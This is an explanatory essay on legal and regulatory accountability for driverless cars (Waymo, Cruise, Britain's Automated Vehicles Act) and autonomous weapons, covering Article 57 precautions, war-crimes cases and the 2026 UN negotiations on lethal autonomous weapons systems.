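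The same calculation supports a narrower restriction. If Waymo could avoid the violations by steering its cars away from buses, and this moved only 1% as many miles to human drivers as a citywide pause would, the break-even risk would fall to about 1 in 16,000. Safety drivers would cost money but would not move any passengers to other cars. A good average safety record can therefore justify running the service, and perhaps rejecting a citywide pause, but it does not justify omitting a precaution that would keep nearly all of the benefit.

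The average is also based on past software. Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles before the August 2025 release caused them to break the law in a new way. Koopman points out that if the behaviour was new, the earlier miles did not predict how safe the cars would be around school buses.

A figure for school buses alone would be more useful, but the available claims conflict. Peña was confident that Waymo's cars were safer around them than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman's rough estimate is that they committed perhaps ten times as many violations. To settle this, one would need to know how often the cars met a stopped bus:

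violation rate = illegal passes / encounters with stopped school buses

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times its cars had encountered stopped school buses. Without that number, a count of violations cannot show whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than human drivers.

There is also a question of fairness, because the passengers and other road users who benefit from Waymo's low crash rate are mostly not the children who face the added risk at a bus stop. The law specifically protects those children, and a human driver cannot escape a ticket for passing a stopped school bus by citing years without a crash.

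### Cruise, 2023

An earlier accident involving Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, showed how dangerous it can be for a car to move when it should stay still. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging the trapped woman about 20 feet underneath it.

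Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because it clears the road, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. The software had not detected her there, and nobody could have corrected the error in the few seconds before the car moved. Both the Cruise car and Waymo's cars at school buses caused or risked harm by moving to avoid blocking traffic. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash.

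California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because regulators said the company had not told them about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection but had not described the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

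The crash was an unusual combination of events, but Cruise had also kept its cars on the road despite more ordinary weaknesses. In November 2023, Sam Biddle reported in The Intercept, citing internal company documents, that Cruise knew its cars might not take extra care around children and had trouble detecting large holes, such as construction pits where people might be working. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with its wing mirror.

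Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority, that every vehicle has some risk of a collision, and that its cars had never hit a child on the road. It had estimated one potential collision with a child per 300 million miles and said that software updates had since reduced the risk. A low estimate is relevant, but this one came from modelling. Cruise's cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver, too few for their clean record to confirm it. Cruise could have kept its cars away from schools and excavations until it had better evidence.

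### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

American regulators had to work out Waymo's obligations through recalls, letters and permits. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, sets out in advance who is accountable for a "no-user-in-charge" journey, in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving.

| Party | Main duty on such a journey |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test for driving itself |
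| Licensed operator | Detect problems during the journey and respond to them |
| Passenger | No duty to drive or to supervise the vehicle |

The *authorised self-driving entity* is the company that puts a vehicle forward for government authorisation, usually its manufacturer or software developer. Its duty lasts as long as the authorisation. The same company may also hold the operator's licence. The self-driving entity would be responsible for a fault like Waymo's prediction error, while the licensed operator would probably be responsible for a remote assistant's wrong answer.

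The Act requires a vehicle to be able to travel both "safely" and "legally", and defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A good average safety record would therefore not be enough for a vehicle that kept breaking a particular rule. Britain has no stop-arm law, but a car that repeatedly ignored school crossing patrols could fail the test without hitting anyone. The Act does not say how many infractions are too many. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers".

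The government can fine a company that fails to meet its requirements, order it to fix a problem, or restrict, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It can impose the kind of pause that the Austin school district could only request. The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, which would cover conduct like Cruise's.

Most of this is not yet in force. The duties depend on regulations, and the government has scheduled the full system of authorisation and operator licensing for the second half of 2027. It planned to open a separate permit scheme under the Act in spring 2026 for earlier pilots of driverless taxis and buses. Permits can include conditions on where and how a service runs, so before a service starts, officials could, for example, prohibit it from operating near schools at opening and closing times.

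## The law of war and weapons that cannot be called back

An army at war often cannot suspend its operations while it looks for a repair, as a taxi company can. The law of war lets it launch attacks that it expects will kill some civilians, but requires it to take precautions, most of them before anyone fires.

The main rules are in Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) treats the precautions Article 57 requires in attacks as customary law, which binds every state.

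### The attacker's duties

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Jensen cites two lawyers, Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who apply this duty to the design of uncrewed vehicles even outside combat. For example, an aircraft that loses its radio link should not crash into civilian property.

The more specific duties apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, a test that lawyers call *proportionality*. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians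 where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians least.

*Feasible precautions* are those that are practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so an attacker does not need to be certain. But under the Protocol, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is not in military use.

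When governments negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland objected that the phrase "plan or decide" could put too much responsibility on junior officers. In response, the official commentary says that the high command must train those officers to make such decisions. Jensen reads the phrase as covering commanders at every level who send an autonomous weapon into battle, so the duties fall on the operator as well as the user.

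### When nobody can cancel

The duty to cancel an attack has always had limits, since some weapons, such as artillery shells, cannot be recalled once fired. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back to the first rock thrown in anger. A shell lands so soon that the facts the gunners checked will rarely have changed. But the Israeli Harpy, a *loitering weapon*, can circle over a chosen area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, which is long enough for a curfew to end or a column of refugees to arrive.

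*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2021) explains that autonomous weapons allow people to decide to use force further in advance. The decision then rests on assumptions about the situation when the weapon strikes. The person who launches it may not know the exact target, place or time.

Jensen accepts that some attacks cannot be cancelled after launch, but argues that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack based on evidence it receives or gathers itself. These positions are hard to reconcile for a weapon that has lost its radio link and cannot detect its own mistake.

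The duty to cancel an attack applies once a mistake "becomes apparent", which suggests that it does not bind a crew that receives no pictures. On its own, this reading would reward an army for cutting the link. The other duties prevent that, because they apply before launch and become more demanding when nobody can cancel the attack later.

A commander who cannot check the target at the moment of the strike has to check beforehand what will be in the area for the whole flight and how reliably the weapon can tell civilian objects from military ones. The duty to choose suitable means favours a weapon that can be recalled, if one is available and would do the job. The proportionality test has to include mistakes that a crew with a working link would have caught. Because the commander cannot cancel the strike later, he or she has to set a boundary, a shutdown time and perhaps an instruction to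 break off if the link fails.

### A loitering weapon over a supply road

Suppose an army has a small loitering weapon that dives onto the first vehicle it identifies as a military lorry. In tests it recognised 80% of military lorries and mistook 2% of civilian lorries for military ones. It normally sends pictures to a crew, who can stop a dive and catch nine in ten of its mistakes, but the enemy has started to jam radio links. The commander plans to launch one weapon on each of 20 nights to destroy ammunition lorries.

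The commander is the operator and the crew are the users. While the link is down, the crew's skill makes no difference. How many strikes hit civilian lorries then depends on traffic as well as on the error rate:

share of strikes that hit civilian lorries = 0.02 × C / (0.02 × C + 0.8 × M)

Here *C* and *M* are the numbers of civilian and military lorries that pass beneath the weapon each hour. On the enemy's main supply road, a night-time curfew reduces civilian traffic to one lorry an hour, and a military lorry passes every four hours. One strike in 11 then hits a civilian lorry. After dawn, 50 civilian lorries an hour use the road while military traffic stays the same, and five strikes in six hit civilian lorries, although the weapon's error rate is 2% in both cases.

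The table shows the expected results of 20 launches if lorries arrive at random. At night, 20 civilian lorries pass through the wider district every hour, and one military lorry passes every two hours. A missile launcher passes every 20 hours. If the commander allows attacks only on launchers, the weapon mistakes one civilian lorry in 2,000 for a launcher.

| Limits of use | Civilian lorries hit | Military vehicles hit |
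|---|---|---|
| Whole district, four hours at night | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Supply road, four hours at night | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| Supply road, four hours at night and four after dawn | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| Supply road, four hours at night, missile launchers only | 0.04 | 3.0 |
| Supply road, four hours at night, radio link working | 0.1 | 11.0 |

Restricting the area to the supply road prevents almost nine-tenths of the civilian hits. It also destroys slightly more military lorries, because each weapon can strike only once and fewer strikes are wasted. Extending the flight past dawn hits about seven more civilian lorries and only one or two more military ones. Allowing only missile launchers as targets almost eliminates the danger to civilians, but leaves nearly all the ammunition lorries intact.

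Article 57 would hardly permit the first option, because the second is practicable and achieves more with far less civilian harm. The flight past dawn also fails because any strike in daylight will probably hit a civilian lorry, so the commander cannot claim to have verified the target.

The four-hour night flight over the supply road is harder to judge. The Protocol does not specify how certain an attacker must be, and soldiers often fire with less than 91% certainty. Lawyers could also dispute whether the proportionality test covers these mistakes. The test weighs harm to civilians from attacks on military targets, but here the weapon targets the civilian lorry itself. If the test does not cover them, only the duties to verify targets and to choose suitable means limit how many such mistakes an army may accept.

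The commander could also order the weapon to break off its attack whenever the link fails. If the enemy jams the link on half of the nights, this order would prevent about half a civilian hit on average over the 20 launches, but it would also halve the number of military lorries destroyed. The enemy would also learn that jamming the link defeats the weapon. Whether the law requires this precaution depends on how much the ammunition matters.

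These figures depend on the tests and on the traffic estimate. If mud on the lorries raised the error rate from 2% to 10%, the expected number of civilian hits over the supply road at night would rise from 1.1 to 4.7. Nobody can call back a weapon in flight, but if the commander spreads the attacks over 20 nights instead of launching all 20 weapons at once, he or she can examine the wreckage after each strike and suspend the next launch.

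### Knowing that some attack will go wrong

Before the first launch, the commander knows that about one of the 20 weapons will probably hit a civilian lorry, but not which weapon. The Protocol's wording suggests that this knowledge is enough to create a duty, because it prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm. An attacker can expect harm without knowing when it will happen or who will be hurt.

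Every weapon fails sometimes, so operators cannot have a duty to prevent every failure, but they can still have a duty to reduce the number of failures by practicable means. The commander in the example can do so simply by ending each flight before dawn. If knowing that a weapon sometimes fails were enough to make an attack unlawful, no army could fight. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, extends this point to people by calling soldiers autonomous weapon systems, since no amount of training can guarantee that they will follow the law.

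A commander who knows that a weapon will sometimes fail, but not how often, cannot do the calculation, and that is a reason for more caution. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that using a weapon whose behaviour and effects people cannot sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful. The army can ask the developer for the error rate, run more tests, or use the weapon only where its errors would do little harm. An army that has tested too little therefore cannot escape blame just because it knew of no specific fault. Spazian and colleagues at UNIDIR were troubled by that defence.

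Corn's example of a weapon whose setting makes its errors less dangerous is the Phalanx gun on American warships, which fires automatically at incoming missiles although it cannot tell civilian objects from military ones. At sea, hardly anything except a missile approaches a ship low and at very high speed. An anti-personnel landmine cannot make the distinction either, but civilians may walk over it. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) cites a similar point by William Boothby, that a weapon unable to tell civilian from military objects is not indiscriminate by nature if its intended use is limited to places and times without civilian objects.

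### Loose mines and missed torpedoes

Governments regulated weapons that could not be recalled long before software could choose targets. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless once they miss.

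Everyone knew that some mine cables would snap and some torpedoes would miss, though nobody could predict which ones. The Convention therefore requires a safeguard in every mine and torpedo. It also requires navies to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. If they stop watching their anchored mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

The Convention applies only if every country in the war has joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article in a US Naval War College journal, the Convention has never strictly applied in a war since 1907. It also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure instead of contact. The article nevertheless concludes that the Convention has influenced customary law on sea mines. The Convention's approach would suit a loitering weapon well, since a timer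 that disarms the weapon before dawn works even if the radio link fails.

### The rockets fired at Zagreb

A court has also considered the guilt of Milan Martić, president of the breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, who ordered an attack with rockets whose spread was well known. On 2 and 3 May 1995, Serb forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring more than 200.

The Orkan was unguided, and Martić's forces fired it from about 50 kilometres away, roughly its maximum range. At that distance a rocket could land anywhere within about a kilometre of its aiming point, and each one scattered 288 bomblets. The defence argued that there were military targets in the city. In 2007 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that their presence did not matter, because the Orkan could not hit a specific target from that distance. It called the rocket an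 indiscriminate weapon and convicted Martić of attacking civilians, among other crimes. The appeal judges upheld that part of the judgment in 2008.

Martić could be convicted without knowing where each rocket would land, because he knew enough about where they might land. That supports a duty based on a known rate of error. But he had threatened to attack Zagreb in retaliation for Croatian operations, so the judges had other evidence of his intentions. The case does not show that a court would convict a commander who tried to hit military lorries and accepted a one-in-11 chance that any given strike would hit the wrong one.

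The same tribunal's later case against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina shows the risk of using a simple numerical test. In 2011 the trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. Corn notes that a group of military experts thought the ruling risked setting a standard incompatible with real operations. In 2012 the appeal judges found no adequate basis for the 200-metre limit and acquitted Gotovina. A court that uses a weapon's known spread as evidence of guilt therefore has to show how accurate the weapon could be in the actual conditions.

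### Weapon reviews before use

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can therefore approve a weapon with restrictions. They could, for example, approve the loitering weapon for roads under curfew but prohibit its use in towns.

Corn argues that these reviews matter more for truly autonomous weapons because field commanders will have very little influence over what such a weapon does after launch. A commander would be like an officer who receives a replacement soldier straight from basic training and has to trust that the training was good. Corn therefore wants lawyers, procurement managers and developers to build compliance with the law into the weapon before an army buys it.

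Corn's argument makes sense for the weapon's error rate, which a commander cannot change. But it understates how much commanders can achieve by limiting where and for how long the weapon operates, as Corn's comparison of the Phalanx and the landmine shows. Commanders also need the reviewers' findings in a form they can use. A 2% error rate recorded only in a procurement office's files is no more help to them than the vague warning about "very long run times" was to Patriot crews in 1991. Jensen adds that a weapon that learns or changes on the battlefield needs further reviews.

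### Intent, recklessness and a known error rate

Failing to take the precautions required by Article 57 is not in itself an international crime, and international law has no agreed definition of the crime of indiscriminate attack, according to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022). A prosecutor would probably have to charge the commander with attacking civilians, which requires both an act and a guilty state of mind.

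The act is fairly easy to prove. Gaeta argues that the person who uses an autonomous weapon carries out the attack, even if a system failure causes the weapon to strike the wrong target. The person's state of mind is harder to prove, and treaties differ in which state of mind they require.

Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" if the attack causes death or serious injury. Spadaro (2023) notes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that, according to the Red Cross commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness, which means knowingly accepting a risk. The Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar view in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb commander at the siege of Sarajevo. Gaeta reads the tribunal's 2003 judgment as requiring that the attack itself be intentional, but only that the attacker be reckless about whether the victims were civilians. A court in Bosnia and Herzegovina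 followed this approach in 2009.

The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) instead makes it a crime to "intentionally" direct attacks against civilians, even if no one is hurt. Under the court's list of the elements of each crime, the accused must have intended both the attack and its civilian target. Spadaro reports that the court's appeal judges have required "virtual certainty" about future consequences.

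Gaeta summarises Marta Bo's argument that if the ICC reads "intentionally" to include the most serious kinds of risk-taking, it can punish most indiscriminate attacks. Otherwise, most of them are not crimes under its statute. The main exception is an attack that the accused knew would cause excessive civilian harm, but the statute lists that crime only for wars between states. Bo and colleagues consider the question of recklessness unsettled.

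In the example, each night launch has about a 5% chance of hitting a civilian lorry. That is far below virtual certainty, but a court that accepts recklessness would have to ask whether the commander took an unreasonable risk. Flying the weapon after dawn would be much easier to prosecute, because a commander who knew the traffic figures would know that a strike was more likely to hit a civilian lorry than a military one.

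Criminal intent is harder to judge when attacks are repeated. It seems better to judge it by what the commander knew and wanted in particular attacks than by the total risk to civilians. The chance of at least one civilian hit is about two in three over 20 night launches and more than 99.99% over 200. A prosecutor could argue that whoever approved all 200 was virtually certain that civilians would be hit. But the same is true of almost any long artillery or bombing campaign, so this argument would make nearly every senior commander a war criminal. The total risk seems better treated as a reason for stricter precautions.

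### Why command responsibility fits people better

Some lawyers want to solve the problem through *command responsibility*, under which a commander can be guilty of crimes subordinates commit. It requires that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. At the ICC, "should have known" is enough for military commanders, so the standard seems well suited to a failure an operator could have foreseen.

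Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that an autonomous weapon can count as a subordinate because a commander can direct it, restrict it to an area or withdraw it. Spadaro replies that commanders can do this with every weapon. Effective control also includes the power to discipline people and refer them for prosecution, and nobody can do either to a machine.

The doctrine of command responsibility also requires an underlying crime, but a machine has no guilty state of mind. Buchan and Tsagourias compare the machine to a soldier with a valid excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, whose commander may still be guilty. Spadaro finds the comparison weak because excuses are exceptional for people, while no machine can form criminal intent. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that it would be unjust to convict commanders for a weapon's actions when they can neither predict nor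 punish those actions.

Crootof's objection is strongest for a fault that nobody knew about. A 2% error rate is predictable enough to plan around. But command responsibility is still the wrong charge for the commander in the example, who was not supervising anyone else's crime. The commander personally decided to launch the weapons, and the law can judge that decision directly.

The doctrine applies as usual between people. Suppose a captain keeps launching the weapon into daylight and a colonel receives reports of burning civilian lorries. Spadaro argues that a first malfunction may not be a crime by anyone but puts both officers on notice. The colonel must then stop further crimes, if necessary by withdrawing the weapon until it is fixed. Even so, the colonel is guilty only if the captain is, so the dispute over recklessness affects both. If the captain's recklessness is not a crime, the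 colonel has failed to prevent an avoidable danger, but there was no war crime for the colonel to prevent.

### The state's responsibility

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The general rules on state responsibility require only that the conduct be attributable to the state and breach one of its obligations. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and the state may have to pay compensation.

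Berenice Boutin has questioned whether harm can be attributed to a state when nobody can intervene after launch, because the link between a person's conduct and the harm may then be too weak. Gaeta rejects the argument because soldiers still decide to use the weapon and their conduct counts as the state's. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) also focuses on the decision to launch, arguing that a commander who cannot foresee that the weapon will attack only lawful targets should not use it. This has to mean foreseeing it with reasonable confidence, because a standard that allowed no possibility of error would rule out nearly every weapon.

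A more serious disagreement is whether an honest mistake breaches the law at all. Pacholska imagines an automated gun at a military base that identifies approaching villagers as a threat. The villagers have fled an attack, are carrying machetes for protection, and ignore the warnings. In one version, the commander asks sentries to check, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander approves the shooting. Pacholska thinks this may be lawful if no further check was feasible. In the other, the gun fires without confirmation, and the state has breached its duties because it left out a practicable check.

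Pacholska bases this on the practice of states including Israel, New Zealand and the United States, and on a 2005 decision of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. The commission found that damage to civilian property did not by itself prove that an attack was unlawful. Gaeta disagrees, arguing that even an honest and reasonable mistake does not excuse breaches of many of the rules, including the prohibition on attacking civilians. On that view, the state is responsible in both versions.

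Even if Pacholska is right, the defence of honest mistake fits the loitering weapon badly. The sentries were mistaken about particular people, but an army that launches a weapon with a known error rate is not mistaken about the overall risk, because it has accepted in advance that some strikes will hit civilian lorries. It has to argue that it took every feasible precaution and that the remaining risk was acceptable.

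A state might also plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control. Pacholska suggests that this usually excuses a simple mechanical malfunction, but a design fault that the state overlooked may show that its weapon review was inadequate. Gaeta thinks the conditions would be hard to meet. The plea is especially weak for a known failure mode, because *force majeure* is not available to a state that has assumed the risk of the event.

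### Whether a responsibility gap remains

Jensen concludes that the existing law leaves "no accountability gap", because Article 57 covers everyone who plans or decides on an attack. Pacholska accepts that there is a gap but attributes it to old weaknesses in the law of war, such as its unclear treatment of mistakes, rather than to artificial intelligence. Corn opposes a ban on autonomous weapons and thinks existing principles can govern them if armies check compliance during development. In 2016 Corn thought it unrealistic to expect international law to restrict their use substantially, but governments negotiating at the United Nations adopted a text on the subject in September 2026.

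Bo and colleagues warn that so many people may contribute to developing and using a weapon that investigators cannot tell who breached which duty, although the weapon's digital logs might help. Spadaro doubts that command responsibility can close the accountability gap and wants a human to have enough control to be directly responsible for what the weapon does.

The two sides partly mean different things by accountability. Jensen includes administrative inquiries and sanctions, citing Laura Dickinson's argument that these can work where criminal law cannot, because they do not require proof of intent. Bo and Spadaro focus mainly on criminal guilt. Somebody may always have a legal duty even if nobody can be convicted of a war crime for breaching it.

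A breach of the law of war can go unprosecuted as a war crime even when no autonomous weapon is involved. In October 2015, the crew of a US gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and destroyed it, killing 42 people. Pacholska, citing the US investigation, gives the attack as an example of a failure to take feasible precautions that breached the law of war. The military disciplined 16 people but did not prosecute anyone for a war crime, because it found that they had not intended to attack a hospital.

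Pacholska is therefore right that the gap is older than autonomous weapons. But these weapons could widen it, because more attacks would depend on a decision someone made hours earlier without seeing the victims, and intent would be harder to prove.

Proposals to close the gap have drawbacks. Spadaro warns that extending command responsibility to machines would punish people without personal fault. Pacholska suggests treating a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state, which would make the state responsible for the weapon's actions even when the commander acted reasonably, but this would not hold any individual to account. Gaeta raises the possibility of making individuals criminally responsible for serious failures to review a weapon, but this idea still needs to be worked out.

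Even without a new treaty, armed forces could make operators more accountable by turning limits on a weapon's use into written orders. If the commander had forbidden flights after dawn and the captain launched one anyway, a military court could convict the captain of disobeying an order without proof that he or she intended to hit civilians.

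## The United Nations text on autonomous weapons, 2026

The law of war requires precautions but does not list the ones needed for autonomous weapons. In September 2026, governments agreed on a non-binding text that names several.

The text comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, which, despite its name, consists mainly of government delegations. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. In 2023, the treaty's members instructed the group to formulate "by consensus" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The result could therefore become a treaty, a political declaration or something else.

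Under the consensus rule, any of the treaty's 128 members can block a text, including the states developing the weapons. The advantage is that the United States, Russia and China at least tolerate any text that passes. The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

### Which weapons the report covers

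The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and thereby causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, examines this wording.

Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. The text covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a category, but may not cover one sent against a particular formation that planners have chosen. The loitering weapon over the supply road would be covered because it chooses which lorry to hit. It would presumably be covered even on nights when the radio link worked, since it can strike without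 its crew.

Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, but the adopted version covers components "operating together". Sari points out that even a distant sensor that might feed data to a weapon could now count as part of the weapon and need a legal review. It is unclear whether the group intended this. A wide definition could help prevent data failures, which often begin outside the weapon. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003, for example, lacked data links to other radars.

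### What the drafts said about foreseeing failure

In den Bosch summarised the adopted report a week later, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report calls for control and human judgement over these weapons, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

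The drafts go through the measures one by one, which the summary does not. Delegations kept changing the drafts until the last evening, so they show what states were discussing and not necessarily what states adopted. The fullest draft to start from is GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025.

**Effects.** The December draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. On 2 September the United States objected that this rule was unclear and that existing prohibitions already covered it, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's debate. It would work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but not create a new prohibition. Two days later Turkey listed paragraph 32, previously this rule's number, among the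 paragraphs that used "must". The rule therefore probably survived as a statement of existing duties, but the group had renumbered some paragraphs that week, so Turkey may have meant a different rule.

Under the December draft, states should restrict the types of targets, the duration and area of use, and the number of engagements. An observer organisation asked for the limit on engagements to be restored, which suggests that the chair's version of early September had dropped it. A cap on engagements would matter little for a loitering weapon that can strike only once, but more for an air defence battery with many interceptors, where the same fault could cause several wrong launches before anyone understood it.

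Under the text, states should ensure that people can switch a weapon off in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. That wording would let a state rely on a remote switch alone, which would not work if the radio link failed. The Hague Convention of 1907 was stricter, requiring mines and torpedoes to have the safeguard built in. In den Bosch's summary of the adopted report does not mention deactivation.

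**Testing.** The December draft recommended testing that included realistic simulations. In September Russia wanted simulations in the operational environment, and the United Arab Emirates wanted them to match the conditions an army expects. In den Bosch explained that the emphasis on simulation was meant to stop armies from using battlefields as testing grounds. That is a good reason, but a simulation contains only the conditions its designers thought of. It would reveal that a sensor mistakes clustered radiators for people only if somebody had included radiators, so field trials away from combat would still be necessary.

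**Changes to a weapon.** The draft also recommended a new review after any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects and attacks targets. Pakistan thought such reviews mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. The United States proposed reviewing only changes that could make the weapon unlawful or substantially alter when its use is lawful. An army would then have to predict what a change will do before deciding whether to examine it, and that prediction can be wrong. The programmers who modified the Patriot's clock software in 1991, for example, thought they were making it more accurate.

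Training should teach personnel the "capabilities and limitations" of a weapon's autonomous functions in the circumstances where they expect to use it. This addresses a failure behind the 2003 shootdowns, when the Army knew that Patriot misclassified aircraft but did not include this in crew training.

Under the text, states should prevent and reduce unintended bias "as much as possible", including in data sets, and do the same for automation bias. The United States wanted to limit the first measure to bias that makes a weapon more likely to attack civilians. That would fit the law of war, but it would leave out errors that endanger an army's own side, such as Patriot's overly broad criteria for recognising missiles. Even the broader version covers only some data failures. The December draft did not separately mention data that are missing, out of date or falsified by an enemy.

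**Investigation.** Under this paragraph, states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. Russia called this interference in domestic affairs and wanted the paragraph deleted. The United States wanted "should" instead of "must". Pakistan replied that the paragraph let each state choose its own procedure, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. On 3 September, In den Bosch cut the paragraph to its essentials, according to a United Nations transcript.

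Near misses and attacks on friendly forces would often fall outside this duty because they break no rule protecting civilians, but they are also among the best sources of warning. An army that investigated only possible violations could miss a fault that had so far caused strikes only on empty ground.

In den Bosch also removed a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, but "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. The paragraph would have applied to the decision to buy a weapon, before any commander had to manage its faults.

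### Four disputed words

The hardest argument was over whether autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

Pakistan made the most complete case for the four words on 2 September. Under the text, people were to judge from a weapon's anticipated effects whether using it would be lawful. They can do so only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). After an incident, no one can be held to account unless investigators can establish what the weapon did and why (traceability and explainability).

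The Patriot battery at Dhahran shows why these qualities are separate. Its clock error was predictable once the Army had the Israeli data, but the battery was still unreliable. Because it had no data recorder, investigators could not be certain why it had failed.

Russia objected that nobody had made clear what "predictable" and "reliable" meant or how armies would apply the terms, though it offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates supported predictability and reliability as aims but also noted the lack of agreed definitions. Turkey objected that the chair had removed "adequately" from before "predictable and reliable". It argued that no complex system, even one operated by people, can guarantee perfect predictability, and asked for the word to be restored or replaced with a similar qualifier.

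These are good arguments for defining or qualifying the words, but not for deleting them. For the loitering weapon, "predictable" could mean that the army has measured how often the weapon mistakes civilian lorries for military ones in each kind of weather and light. "Reliable" could mean that this error rate stays below a stated limit. Neither definition requires anyone to know in advance which strike will go wrong.

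The United States raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that the law of war contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon and that any such requirement must be tied to the existing rules on attacks. It did not reject the idea altogether, since it proposed that states test weapons to assess their reliability.

Pakistan's argument largely resolves this for predictability and reliability, since an attacker cannot verify targets or weigh civilian harm without some idea of how the weapon behaves. It is less convincing for explainability, because a commander with good figures on a weapon's errors can plan around those errors even if no engineer can explain each one.

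### The last day of negotiations

In its January *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore a deleted passage that required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The four adjectives were back in the draft by July, and In den Bosch kept them on 3 September with added clarifications.

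IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours the next day revising the document. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that the American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

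The Post relied on three anonymous sources and on documents it had seen, and neither government answered its questions. But both governments had objected to the same words in open session two days earlier. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone from the text.

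The remaining requirement, that people can understand a weapon and its expected effects, is weaker because an army can understand that a weapon is unreliable and still use it. Whether it may do so depends on the older rules about precautions and excessive harm.

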